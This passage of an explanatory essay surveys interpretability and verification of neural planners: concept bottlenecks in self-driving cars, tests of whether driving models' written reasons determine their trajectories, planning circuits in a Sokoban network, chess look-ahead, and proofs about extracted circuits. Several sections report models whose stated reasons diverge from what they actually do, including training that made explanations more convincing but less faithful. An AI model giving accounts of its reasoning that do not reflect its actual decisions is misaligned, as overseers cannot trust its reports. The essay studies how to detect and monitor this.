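If $f$ is small, engineers can read it and prove things about it, for instance that the car always brakes when the score for "stopped vehicle ahead" is above 0.5. They can also change a concept's score by hand and calculate exactly what happens to the decision.

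Concept names can still be misleading. Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and during training the network can learn to encode other information in the decimals. For example, it might score "stopped vehicle ahead" at 0.91 for a car and 0.93 for a bus, and its second part could learn to treat the two differently. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but the planner might then drive worse. A planner without a concept for flooded roads would either ignore floods or respond to them through a concept with a different name.

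### CW-Net

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) adds a bottleneck to an existing driving planner. Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues), and published the work in *Nature* in September 2026.

The original planner calculates activations $h$ for its candidate trajectories, and a final reward layer turns them into scores. The car follows the trajectory with the best score. CW-Net freezes everything up to the reward layer and replaces that layer with a concept classifier and a new reward layer:

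$$r = f(h) \quad \text{becomes} \quad r = f'\big(g(h)\big)$$

The classifier $g$ estimates concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the new layer $f'$ receives only those estimates. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million labelled scenes and trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. A display shows the active concepts while the car drives.

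The bottleneck seems to reduce driving performance only slightly. Motional engineer Momchil Tomov, who worked on the project, puts the difference at less than 1% in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026). Two of the scores in the preprint differ by slightly more, 1.1% and 1.3%. The new planner could still do much worse in a rare situation without much effect on average scores like these.

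The concepts themselves are much less accurate. The preprint gives a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. Suppose a concept with these figures is present in 100 of 10,000 scenes. The classifier finds it in 77 of them but also reports it in about 258 scenes where it is absent, so someone watching the display would see more than three false reports for every correct one. This is partly because the concept is rare, since the 258 errors are only 2.6% of the scenes without it. Surprisingly, a planner can drive well on such noisy concepts, possibly because the reward layer uses the exact scores, which may carry more information than the concept names convey.

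Three cases from the road tests show how drivers used the display. In the first, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

In the second case, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, so the driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display indicated otherwise, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis found that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. Tomov writes that other parts of the car had detected the cyclist correctly, but the planner did not use that information.

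For the third case, which involved parked vehicles, the researchers used a different version of CW-Net. The concept classifier ran alongside the original planner, which kept its own reward layer. The classifier was therefore effectively a probe, and the display could have shown concepts that had no influence on the car.

Kenny and colleagues also ran online experiments with 120 people, based on real driving in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations made participants significantly better at predicting what the car would do. That is useful for a safety driver, but it doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful, because a probe that happened to activate before the car braked would also help people predict braking.

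### Is CW-Net causally faithful?

The researchers call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful, meaning that the concepts on the display determine the decision. In the main version, this is true of the last step because the new reward layer takes only those concepts as input, which is an advantage over a probe. But the explanations apply to the planner with CW-Net installed, and the original planner may have chosen similar trajectories for other reasons.

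Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist case is a counterexample because the emergency system braked without using any concept. An explanation of the planner doesn't cover other parts of the car that can override the planner.

It also remains unclear how the network derives the concepts from the scene. In the cone case, the explanation correctly attributed the stop to a high score for a stopped vehicle, but there was no stopped vehicle on the road, and nobody could tell from the display why the score was high.

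This divides verification of the planner into an easy part and a hard part. An engineer might prove that the reward layer always ranks a stopping trajectory highest when the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is above some threshold. But the car is safe only if the score exceeds the threshold whenever there is a stopped vehicle, and a recall of 77% means the classifier misses almost a quarter of them. Engineers would need an error bound or a contract for the concepts, as they do for a perception network.

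### Intermediate maps

Many driving systems whose parts are trained together still produce a map of lanes and objects before they output a trajectory. The map is easier to check than a concept such as "close to cyclist", because engineers can compare its distances with laser measurements. How much they can learn about the trajectory from the map depends on how the parts connect.

If the network computes the map and the trajectory separately from the same activations, the map is a built-in probe, and deleting a stopped vehicle from it would not change the trajectory. If the planner receives only the map, the map is a bottleneck, and a proof about how the planner responds to maps covers every decision. Waymo's model lies between these designs because its planner receives both objects and learned codes. Such a planner could brake correctly for a vehicle that is missing from the map, or ignore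 one that the map shows.

Written explanations raise the same problem. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that produce reasoning, notes that some generate text and a trajectory from the same visual features without making the trajectory depend on the text.

### Written reasons in Alpamayo

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a short reason before they produce a trajectory, for example that the car should slow down because the light ahead is red. In the design described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a vision-language model writes the reason from camera images and the car's recent motion. A second network, the trajectory decoder, then generates about six seconds of driving. It receives the first model's internal numbers for the reason, the images and the motion, so the reason can influence the trajectory, but information can also reach the decoder without passing through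 the reason.

Learning to write reasons improved the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six trajectories had an average error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a model that learned only trajectories. The car left the road in 11% of 75 hard simulated scenarios, down from 17%. These results don't show that any particular reason determined the trajectory that followed it.

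NVIDIA therefore also measured whether the two agree. A program converts the trajectory into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with the behaviour that the text describes. NVIDIA used this check to compare several ways of training a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Agreement with trajectory | Trajectory error |
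|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Also rewarding good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Also rewarding good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding only the quality of the model's reasons made its explanations more convincing but its trajectory less likely to match them. An engineer who judged the model by its explanations would have preferred the second version to the first, although the second drove slightly less accurately. The third version is better on every measure, but NVIDIA appears to have trained it with the same kind of check used to calculate the agreement score.

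### Does the trajectory depend on the reason?

The most direct test is to change the reason and keep the images the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. They deleted the text, or rewrote it so that it called for a different manoeuvre, and measured how far the trajectory moved on average. From this they subtracted the movement that a harmless paraphrase caused. They also blanked the cameras for comparison, and counted how often the unedited text and trajectory agreed on left or right. These are the results for the three models they tested on NVIDIA's driving data:

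| Model | Text deleted | Manoeuvre rewritten | Cameras blanked | Stated direction matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually gave the correct direction, but rewriting the text affected the trajectory less than removing it did. Agreement between the text and the trajectory is therefore poor evidence that the trajectory depends on the stated reason. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions as input, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the text and the turn.

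The Alpamayo models show the reverse pattern. Rewriting the reason moved Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, so the text has some influence. But the stated direction matched the trajectory only about as often as expected by chance. The test probably makes the model look worse than it is, because it used only the side on which the trajectory ended. A car that moved slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend would count as a mismatch.

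Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the camera images. If the text gave a truck as the reason for slowing, for example, they removed the truck and reran the model. The new text consistently omitted the removed object, which suggests that the stated reasons respond to what is in the scene. But the new trajectory did not always follow the manoeuvre described in the new text.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, taking lanes into account. They first judged the model's stated reasons without looking at the trajectories. A third were unreliable, mostly because they described something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Reasons for keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The trajectory matched 74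 of the 100 reliable reasons, so about half of all outputs had both a reliable reason and a matching trajectory. The researchers chose the scenes to cover many kinds of situation, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary driving.

Yu and colleagues propose using the reason as a specification that a monitor can check while the car drives. Of the 26 trajectories that contradicted a reliable reason, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. So a mismatch is a useful warning even if the reason did not cause the trajectory. The best automatic monitor caught most of the unsafe mismatches but often raised false alarms. A monitor that only checks for mismatches also cannot catch an unsafe trajectory that matches its reason.

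### What a faithful reason would require

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The trajectories often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

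They also define faithfulness strictly. Changing the stated decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" must make the model turn right, and the model must have no way to recover the original plan from the images. Agreement between text and trajectory is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can compute its trajectory first and then generate text that matches it.

Alpamayo can't meet this definition because its trajectory decoder also receives information from the images. Probably no driving model could meet it with a single sentence. "Slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't specify where the kerb is or how sharply the road bends, so the decoder needs the images to steer. A more realistic requirement would be that the sentence determines the manoeuvre and the images supply the details. The rewriting experiments suggest that current models don't meet this requirement either.

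Foutter and colleagues tried to make the reasoning more faithful by using a second model to score how well each step fits the images, the previous step and the action. Training on these scores raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method. The measure still relies on observed outputs, so it can't rule out that the images influence the action in ways the reasoning doesn't show.

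### Rules that act on stated facts

A model can also output facts about the scene for an ordinary program to act on. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar et al., 2026) tested this with a frozen planner that proposes 32 paths and picks one. A vision-language model generated a fact sheet for each scene, with entries such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the free distance ahead.

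The researchers found no detectable benefit from giving the facts to two learned components that helped choose the path. They then wrote a fixed check that removes any path that contradicts the facts, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light or going more than three metres beyond the free distance. An engineer can trace every change this check makes to a particular fact, whether the fact is right or wrong.

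On a set of difficult scenes, the check raised the driving score by 2.4 points. Part of the gain may come from simply changing the path, regardless of the facts. Compared with a control that changed the path in the same scenes without using the facts, the gain was 2.0 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. With exact facts from maps and human labels, the corresponding gain was 3.6 points, and the range excluded zero. Inaccurate facts therefore seem to be part of the problem, as the model missed about a third of the red lights in real images.

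The check is simple enough to verify, but if every path contradicts the fact sheet, the car follows the planner's original choice. Engineers could therefore prove that the car's path agrees with the fact sheet only in scenes where at least one path passes the check. They could make the car stop when no path passes, but it could then also stop because the model got a fact wrong. In the researchers' full system, a related rule that only limited how far the car could travel lowered the score on ordinary scenes from 90.2 to 88.2.

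## Can the algorithm inside a planning network be recovered?

Researchers have recovered a large part of the planning algorithm in one small network that plays a puzzle game, and complete algorithms from some even smaller networks. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a network's weights and activations into steps a person can understand. A probe might show that a driving network represents the distance to a stopped vehicle, but to work out how the car would behave in an untested situation, engineers need the steps that turn this distance into braking. The best results so far come from games and small artificial tasks rather than driving.

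### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The levels in the studies below have four boxes and an 8-by-8 playable area. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. Players therefore have to think many moves ahead. In general, Sokoban is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

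The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) with 1.29 million parameters. It is recurrent and runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network calculates a square's new value from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours, using small tables of weights called kernels. It uses the same kernels for every square.

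The network was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each move. It had no built-in search method or model of the game's rules.

### Signs of a plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) let the network process the opening position for six additional steps before it moved, which raised its success rate by 4.7%. The network also sometimes walks in circles before it pushes a box, which gives it extra steps on its own. Both observations suggest planning, but they don't show what the network computes during the extra steps.

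*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for the network's plan. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own movements. Both did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes got more accurate as the network had more time to compute.

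They then tested whether the network uses these routes. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. Using directions from the probes, they edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

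This is good evidence that a plan guides the agent's moves. Bush and colleagues also noticed that the routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, but they could not tell from the probes which weights caused this.

### Channels that store future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were unnecessary, because single channels already hold the plan. A high value at some square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will get pushed to the right. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups:

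| Group | What a high value indicates | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A box will leave this square in a certain direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent will leave this square in a certain direction | 10 |
| Combined path | A mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move | 8 |
| Objects | Mostly the positions of targets | 8 |
| No label | Unknown | 21 |

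The 59 channels for box movement, agent movement and combined paths are called path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. The network needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the value moves to a short-term channel.

### How the network builds and prunes a route

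Once the researchers knew what the channels meant, they could read parts of the algorithm from the weights that connect them. Take a straight corridor with squares numbered from left to right, and let $r_i$ be the value of the "box right" channel at square $i$. In simplified form, the network updates it like this:

$$r_i^{\text{new}} = s\big(r_i + a\,r_{i-1} + b\,r_{i+1} + n_i\big)$$

The function $s$ keeps the result within a fixed range, $a$ and $b$ are positive weights, and $n_i$ is negative at walls and other places where the route must stop.

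Suppose a box is on square 1 and a target is on square 7, so the box must be pushed right from each of squares 1 to 6. The network first raises the value next to the objects it detects, at squares 1 and 6. The term with $a$ extends the route forwards, because a box pushed right from square 1 lands on square 2 and can continue from there. The term with $b$ extends it backwards, because a box can only be pushed from square 6 if it got there from square 5. After one update the route covers squares 1, 2, 5 and 6, and after another the two halves meet.

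Taufeeque and colleagues call the weights that do this "plan extension kernels". Other kernels pass values between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn a corner. These are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so the network tends to continue in a straight line where possible.

The same kernels also remove dead ends. If square 4 is a wall, $n_4$ makes $r_4$ negative. The term with $b$ then lowers $r_3$, and the next update lowers $r_2$. The route disappears square by square, starting at the wall, and another can replace it. In one large level, the search reached a wall, backtracked to an earlier junction and found the correct route from there. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

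Sometimes two routes are equally good, such as right then down, or down then right. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions reduce each other's values, so a slightly stronger route soon suppresses the other. When the researchers deleted the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

This partly revises the 2024 paper. Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had searched for a number representing each plan's value and found none. The later analysis suggests that a route's strength in the path channels plays a similar role to such a number.

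### Testing the explanation

An explanation of this kind could fit a few examples and still be wrong, so the tests matter more than the diagrams. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recalculate those channels from the current picture. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the 37 other channels. The difference in group size explains only part of this gap, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

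They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, using 10,000 recorded moves. The scores give the share of cases in which this worked:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
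| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, since those channels come just before the output. The 86.3% for box movement is more informative, though it is only slightly above the earlier probe's score. The agent's channels score lower partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it isn't.

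The most impressive test used the explanation to repair a failure. The network trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and fails on some larger ones because the values in its path channels fade as a route gets longer. For instance, if each extension multiplied the value by 0.8, 11% would be left after ten squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the factor to 0.96 and leave 66%.

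The researchers scaled up the kernels that maintain the plan, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level it had previously failed. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a plan on a 40 by 40 board becoming chaotic at 1.4. In the simplified example, a factor of 1.4 would make values grow with distance instead of fading, which may be why that factor fails. Scaling all the network's weights worked less well, so the explanation was right about which weights to scale.

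The account also predicted that the network usually picks the shortest route only because a short route tends to connect first. The network's scores would not reveal this. When the researchers started it with a 13-step route and a 7-step route, each missing its last two squares, the network chose the longer one. An engineer who had only watched it play might have written a specification saying that it takes the shortest route.

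Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels. Most also had the pattern of competition between directions. A program labelled the channels in these networks, so this evidence is less detailed than the analysis of the original, but it suggests that this training typically produces the algorithm.

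### What is missing from the Sokoban explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as partial. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label, and the labels of the others are approximate. They also predicted the channels' values from the objects on the board and the future moves. These predictions correlated with the real values at an average of 66% for box movement channels and about 50% for agent movement channels.

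The researchers also can't explain some of the network's behaviour. It may shorten its walking route by pushing one box for a few steps, switching to another, and then returning to the first, but they don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

Most importantly, there is no program that could replace the network. The diagrams and kernels explain how a typical plan develops, but nobody can run them on a new level to get the network's next move, so the explanation has no measured fidelity, unlike a distilled decision tree. It also can't show, for example, whether the network ever pushes a box into a corner by mistake, because that might depend on an unlabelled channel.

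The partial explanation is still useful. The box probe from the 2024 study predicted pushes up to 50 moves ahead with more than 90% accuracy, so a monitor could read the plan and warn about a bad push well before it happened. In a car, a warning a few seconds before a dangerous manoeuvre would be valuable.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The algorithm inside a larger network is less completely understood. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a separate search program, but the paper examines only the network that proposes moves. This network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

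The test used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle had a single winning sequence of at least three moves (the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move). If the network looks ahead, it should store information about the third move before it chooses the first.

The researchers used activation patching to find this information. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. In layer 10, near the end of the network, patching the square where the player's next move would land had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. This was more than three times as large as the effect of patching the most important unrelated square in that layer.

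They also traced part of this information's route. An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between positions, which here are squares. One head often moved information from the later move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing a single number in this head, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, could reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

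These results make it hard to argue that the network relies only on patterns in the current position. But Jenner and colleagues do not claim to know the network's algorithm, and they did not test whether it compares different sequences of moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that it considers alternative sequences and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this behavior varied strongly with the position.

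### When later layers override the answer

Even a correctly identified algorithm may not determine what a network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would output if it stopped at a given layer, for each layer in turn. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Some of these moves were immediate checkmates.

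The look-ahead mechanism worked much as usual in these puzzles. The landing square of the player's next move still had a large effect, and probes could still predict that move with up to 79% accuracy. The answer changed because the last layers shifted towards safer moves. Preferring safer moves makes sense in most games, but 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers edited the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They did not determine exactly how the weights produce the preference.

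This is a more serious problem for verification than a few unlabelled channels. An engineer might find the mechanism a driving network uses to detect that it must brake, confirm that it works in every test, and still be wrong about whether the car will brake if a later layer sometimes overrides it. The explanation has to include everything between the mechanism and the output.

### Turning small networks into Python

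Software can recover the whole algorithm from some very small networks. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) presented MIPS, a method that converts recurrent networks into Python code. They tested it on 62 tasks involving lists of bits or whole numbers, such as adding two binary numbers or finding the largest number so far, and it produced a fully accurate program for 32.

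MIPS first trains the smallest recurrent network it can find that performs the task perfectly, and simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then looks for whole numbers or bits hidden in the values that the network carries from step to step. If these values are always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, for example, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, and the values can be written as

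$$1.5\,k + 0.2 \quad \text{with } k = 1, 2, 4, 5$$

The network stores the whole number $k$. MIPS makes a table of how $k$ changes with each input and searches for the simplest formula that fits the table.

In the network for binary addition, the stored values formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits. One bit is the current digit of the sum and the other is the carry. If $x$ and $y$ are the next digits of the two numbers and $c$ is the carry, the program that MIPS found calculates

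$$\text{digit} = (x + y + c) \bmod 2, \qquad \text{new carry} = 1 \text{ if } x + y + c > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The program adds numbers the way people do on paper. The researchers used the verification tool Dafny to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers longer than those in the tests.

MIPS's failures show that it depends on clean, discrete internal values. It could not extract a program for finding the most common number in a list, because the network stored its information in continuous quantities. In other cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and no simple formula fitted every entry. The researchers also excluded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate of 32 out of 62 applies only to networks that made no mistakes in testing. A network that estimates distances from camera images constantly makes small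 errors, and its task does not require it to store whole numbers.

### Curves and edges in image networks

Researchers have recovered some early steps of perception but no complete algorithm for recognising objects. Taufeeque and colleagues cite earlier studies that found circuits for edges and curves in image networks. A circuit is a group of connected units that together compute something recognisable. For example, a unit can detect a curve by taking a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units that respond to short lines. The weights are positive for lines that follow the curve and negative for lines that cross it.

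According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this research labelled features very thoroughly but explained the weights of only a small part of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers can also check a curve-detecting circuit against the definition of a curve, but they have no such definition for a pedestrian.

### Networks trained to be readable

Engineers can train a network to be easier to read instead of deciphering an ordinary one. One approach forces most of a transformer's weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain. Another restricts the operations a network can perform. *Weights to Code* (2026) reports extracting programs from a "Discrete Transformer" designed for this purpose. When the model had one layer, two attention heads and one small block for further calculations, extraction succeeded in all three training runs on each of three simple tasks, producing programs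 of 22 to 31 lines. Extraction never succeeded when the model had no attention heads.

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) went further by making a proof part of the procedure. Their system learns small networks that answer questions about families and graphs, such as whether someone has a father or whether one point is reachable from another within four steps. Training also determines which units and connections to keep. A program then turns the finished network into a logical formula and tries to prove that the formula matches the intended rule for families or graphs of any size.

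When asked whether a person has a father, one network always gave an output between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. The network answers "yes" when the output is zero or higher, so these ranges prove that it computes the rule exactly, apart from rounding errors.

The researchers trained ten networks for each of 14 tasks. The proof succeeded for 74 of 100 networks on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on the auxiliary ones, and at least one network passed for every task. Verified networks can then be combined to perform new tasks. For example, a new network learned to decide whether a point is reachable within six steps by combining existing networks for two and four steps.

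Perfect test results did not guarantee that a network could be verified. For the relation "is a sister of", six of the ten networks made no errors on the test data, but the procedure verified only one. The proof also requires someone to supply the correct formula, which is easy for family relations and may be possible for some planning rules, but is not possible for perception.

### What made these successes possible?

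The more complete explanations come from the smaller networks:

| Network | Size | What researchers recovered | Program that can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks converted by MIPS | At most 81 numbers carried between steps | The whole algorithm on 32 of 62 tasks | Yes, on those 32 |
| Sokoban network | 1.29 million parameters | How it stores, extends and prunes plans | No |
| Leela's network | 109 million parameters | Evidence of look-ahead and some components involved | No |

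How closely a network's parts correspond to the task also matters, not just its size. In the Sokoban network, every channel has one number per square, so researchers could lay it over the board and look for a pattern. Leela's network also has separate activations for each square. A network that turns camera images directly into steering has no such layout. Driving networks that produce an overhead map of the road are more like the board-game networks, and may be a better place to look for a planning algorithm.

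The researchers also knew what to look for. People have written search programs for Sokoban and chess for decades, so a plan that grows from both ends was a familiar idea when the first signs of it appeared. If a driving network uses a method nobody has thought of, its activations may look like noise even on careful inspection.

Finally, ideas are easy to test in a game. Researchers can build a level with two equal routes, edit one channel and see which route the agent takes. Driving simulators allow similar experiments, but a realistic scene contains many more details that could explain the result.

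NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super is more than 26,000 times as large as the Sokoban network. At one channel per minute, a person could inspect the whole Sokoban network in under two hours, but for a model the size of Alpamayo 2 Super, even the inspection would need automation.

### Can AI models do the reverse engineering?

By late 2026, AI models could recover the complete algorithm of some small networks within minutes, but the clearest successes involved networks that an AI model or a program had written. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) used a network for a simple version of the video game Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the network's 20,486 weights directly instead of training it, and only 815 of them were nonzero.

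The researchers gave the weights and the rules of the game to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They let the models analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network. Astra took about four minutes to translate the network into a Python program, and Opus 5.5 took about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also show how the network plays: it works out where the ball will land, moves the paddle there, and ignores the bricks. The Sokoban research has not produced a replacement program of this kind.

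Ordinary training produces much less orderly weights. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and asked Astra to describe each game from the raw weights. Astra recovered all three layouts, including the nine holes in a game of Whac-A-Mole. But it incorrectly described how the agent hits a mole, and in another game it did not identify an enemy ship as the source of the objects the agent had to avoid. A simple heat map of the first layer's weights shows much of the same layout.

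The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Astra could use Python on the Breakout network but had no tools for the trained networks. Still, *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Astra passed all 478 tests on networks whose weights a program had constructed, including some with deliberately scrambled designs, but its success rate on networks with learned weights fell as the tasks got harder.

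Neither paper measures how much work AI has saved in interpretability research. Goworek and colleagues expect models to be useful for repetitive inspection even if they are no better at it than people, and labelling the Sokoban network's channels is that kind of work. The network would also be a good test of whether AI can do more than repetitive inspection. Researchers could give a model full access to the weights and a simulator, ask it to write a program that chooses the same moves as the network, and count the disagreements automatically.

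## When does a proof about the extracted part hold for the real system?

A proof about an extracted model holds for a car that runs that model. If the car keeps its original network, engineers have to show that the network's outputs stay close enough to the model's, either in every situation within a stated set or with a known probability. They can also leave the network unexplained and instead prove properties of a monitor and a simple fallback controller that takes over near danger.

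### Running the extracted model

At 20 metres per second, a car that runs the 30-metre braking rule from the section on decision trees needs 27 metres to stop, so it stops 3 metres short of the stationary vehicle. The car has no other planner whose behaviour could differ from the rule. The proof still assumes that the measured distance is right, the brakes work, and the car's code implements the rule correctly.

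AI tools can now help write proofs that a computer checks. For example, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff used them to translate the proofs for *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* into the language of the proof checker Lean.

A distilled planner is ordinary code. If AI also makes proofs about such code easy to produce, the main obstacle will be extracting a program that drives well enough to replace the network. Results so far are mixed, because the extracted racing programs were slower than their networks and no method works on raw camera images.

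### Bounding the difference everywhere

Now suppose the car keeps its network, and a verifier proves that at every speed up to 20 metres per second, the network brakes as hard as the rule and starts at most 2.5 metres later. The car then starts braking at 27.5 metres or more and stops with at least half a metre to spare, so the safety margin covers the later start.

If the best provable bound is 4 metres, the proof fails because a car that starts braking at 26 metres hits the vehicle at 4 metres per second. The bound may be loose, and the real network may never be that late, but engineers cannot tell without further work.

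Every difference between the network and the rule uses up part of the same 3-metre margin. A network that starts braking 2.5 metres late has to brake at about 7.85 metres per second squared or harder, while the rule brakes at 8. If perception also overstates the distance by more than half a metre, the car may crash even with full braking. The margin also shrinks as speed rises, and above about 20.2 metres per second a 2.5-metre delay exceeds it.

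Engineers also have to choose a suitable measure of the difference between the rule and the network. At 28 metres, the rule brakes fully while a network that brakes slightly late has not yet started, so their outputs differ by the largest possible amount even though the car is safe. Near a threshold like this, the proof needs a bound on how late the network brakes, because a bound on the difference in outputs is useless.

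For a property of one decision, it is usually better to prove the property on the network directly, since a verifier that can bound the difference between the network and the extracted model could do that too. The extracted model helps more with whole journeys, because the verifier has to analyse the network only for single decisions and can use the simple extracted rule for the long calculation over many steps. Engineers can also reuse the same bound for other properties.

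### Circuits that provably match the network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calculates bounds of this kind for circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting every component outside it to a fixed value, such as zero, and checking on sample inputs whether the output stays about the same. Hadad and colleagues joined the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, so that the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the two outputs stay within a tolerance of each other for every input in small neighbourhoods around the given images.

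Their search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. A component stays out only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches. For comparison, they ran the same search with sampled inputs in place of proofs, and then checked how many of those circuits matched the network throughout the neighbourhoods:

| Images | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that matched throughout | Size of proved circuits | Time per proved circuit |
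|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| Taxiway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than half a second on average, but its circuits were unreliable. On the taxiway images, fewer than one in ten of them matched the network throughout, and the proved circuits needed only about one more filter.

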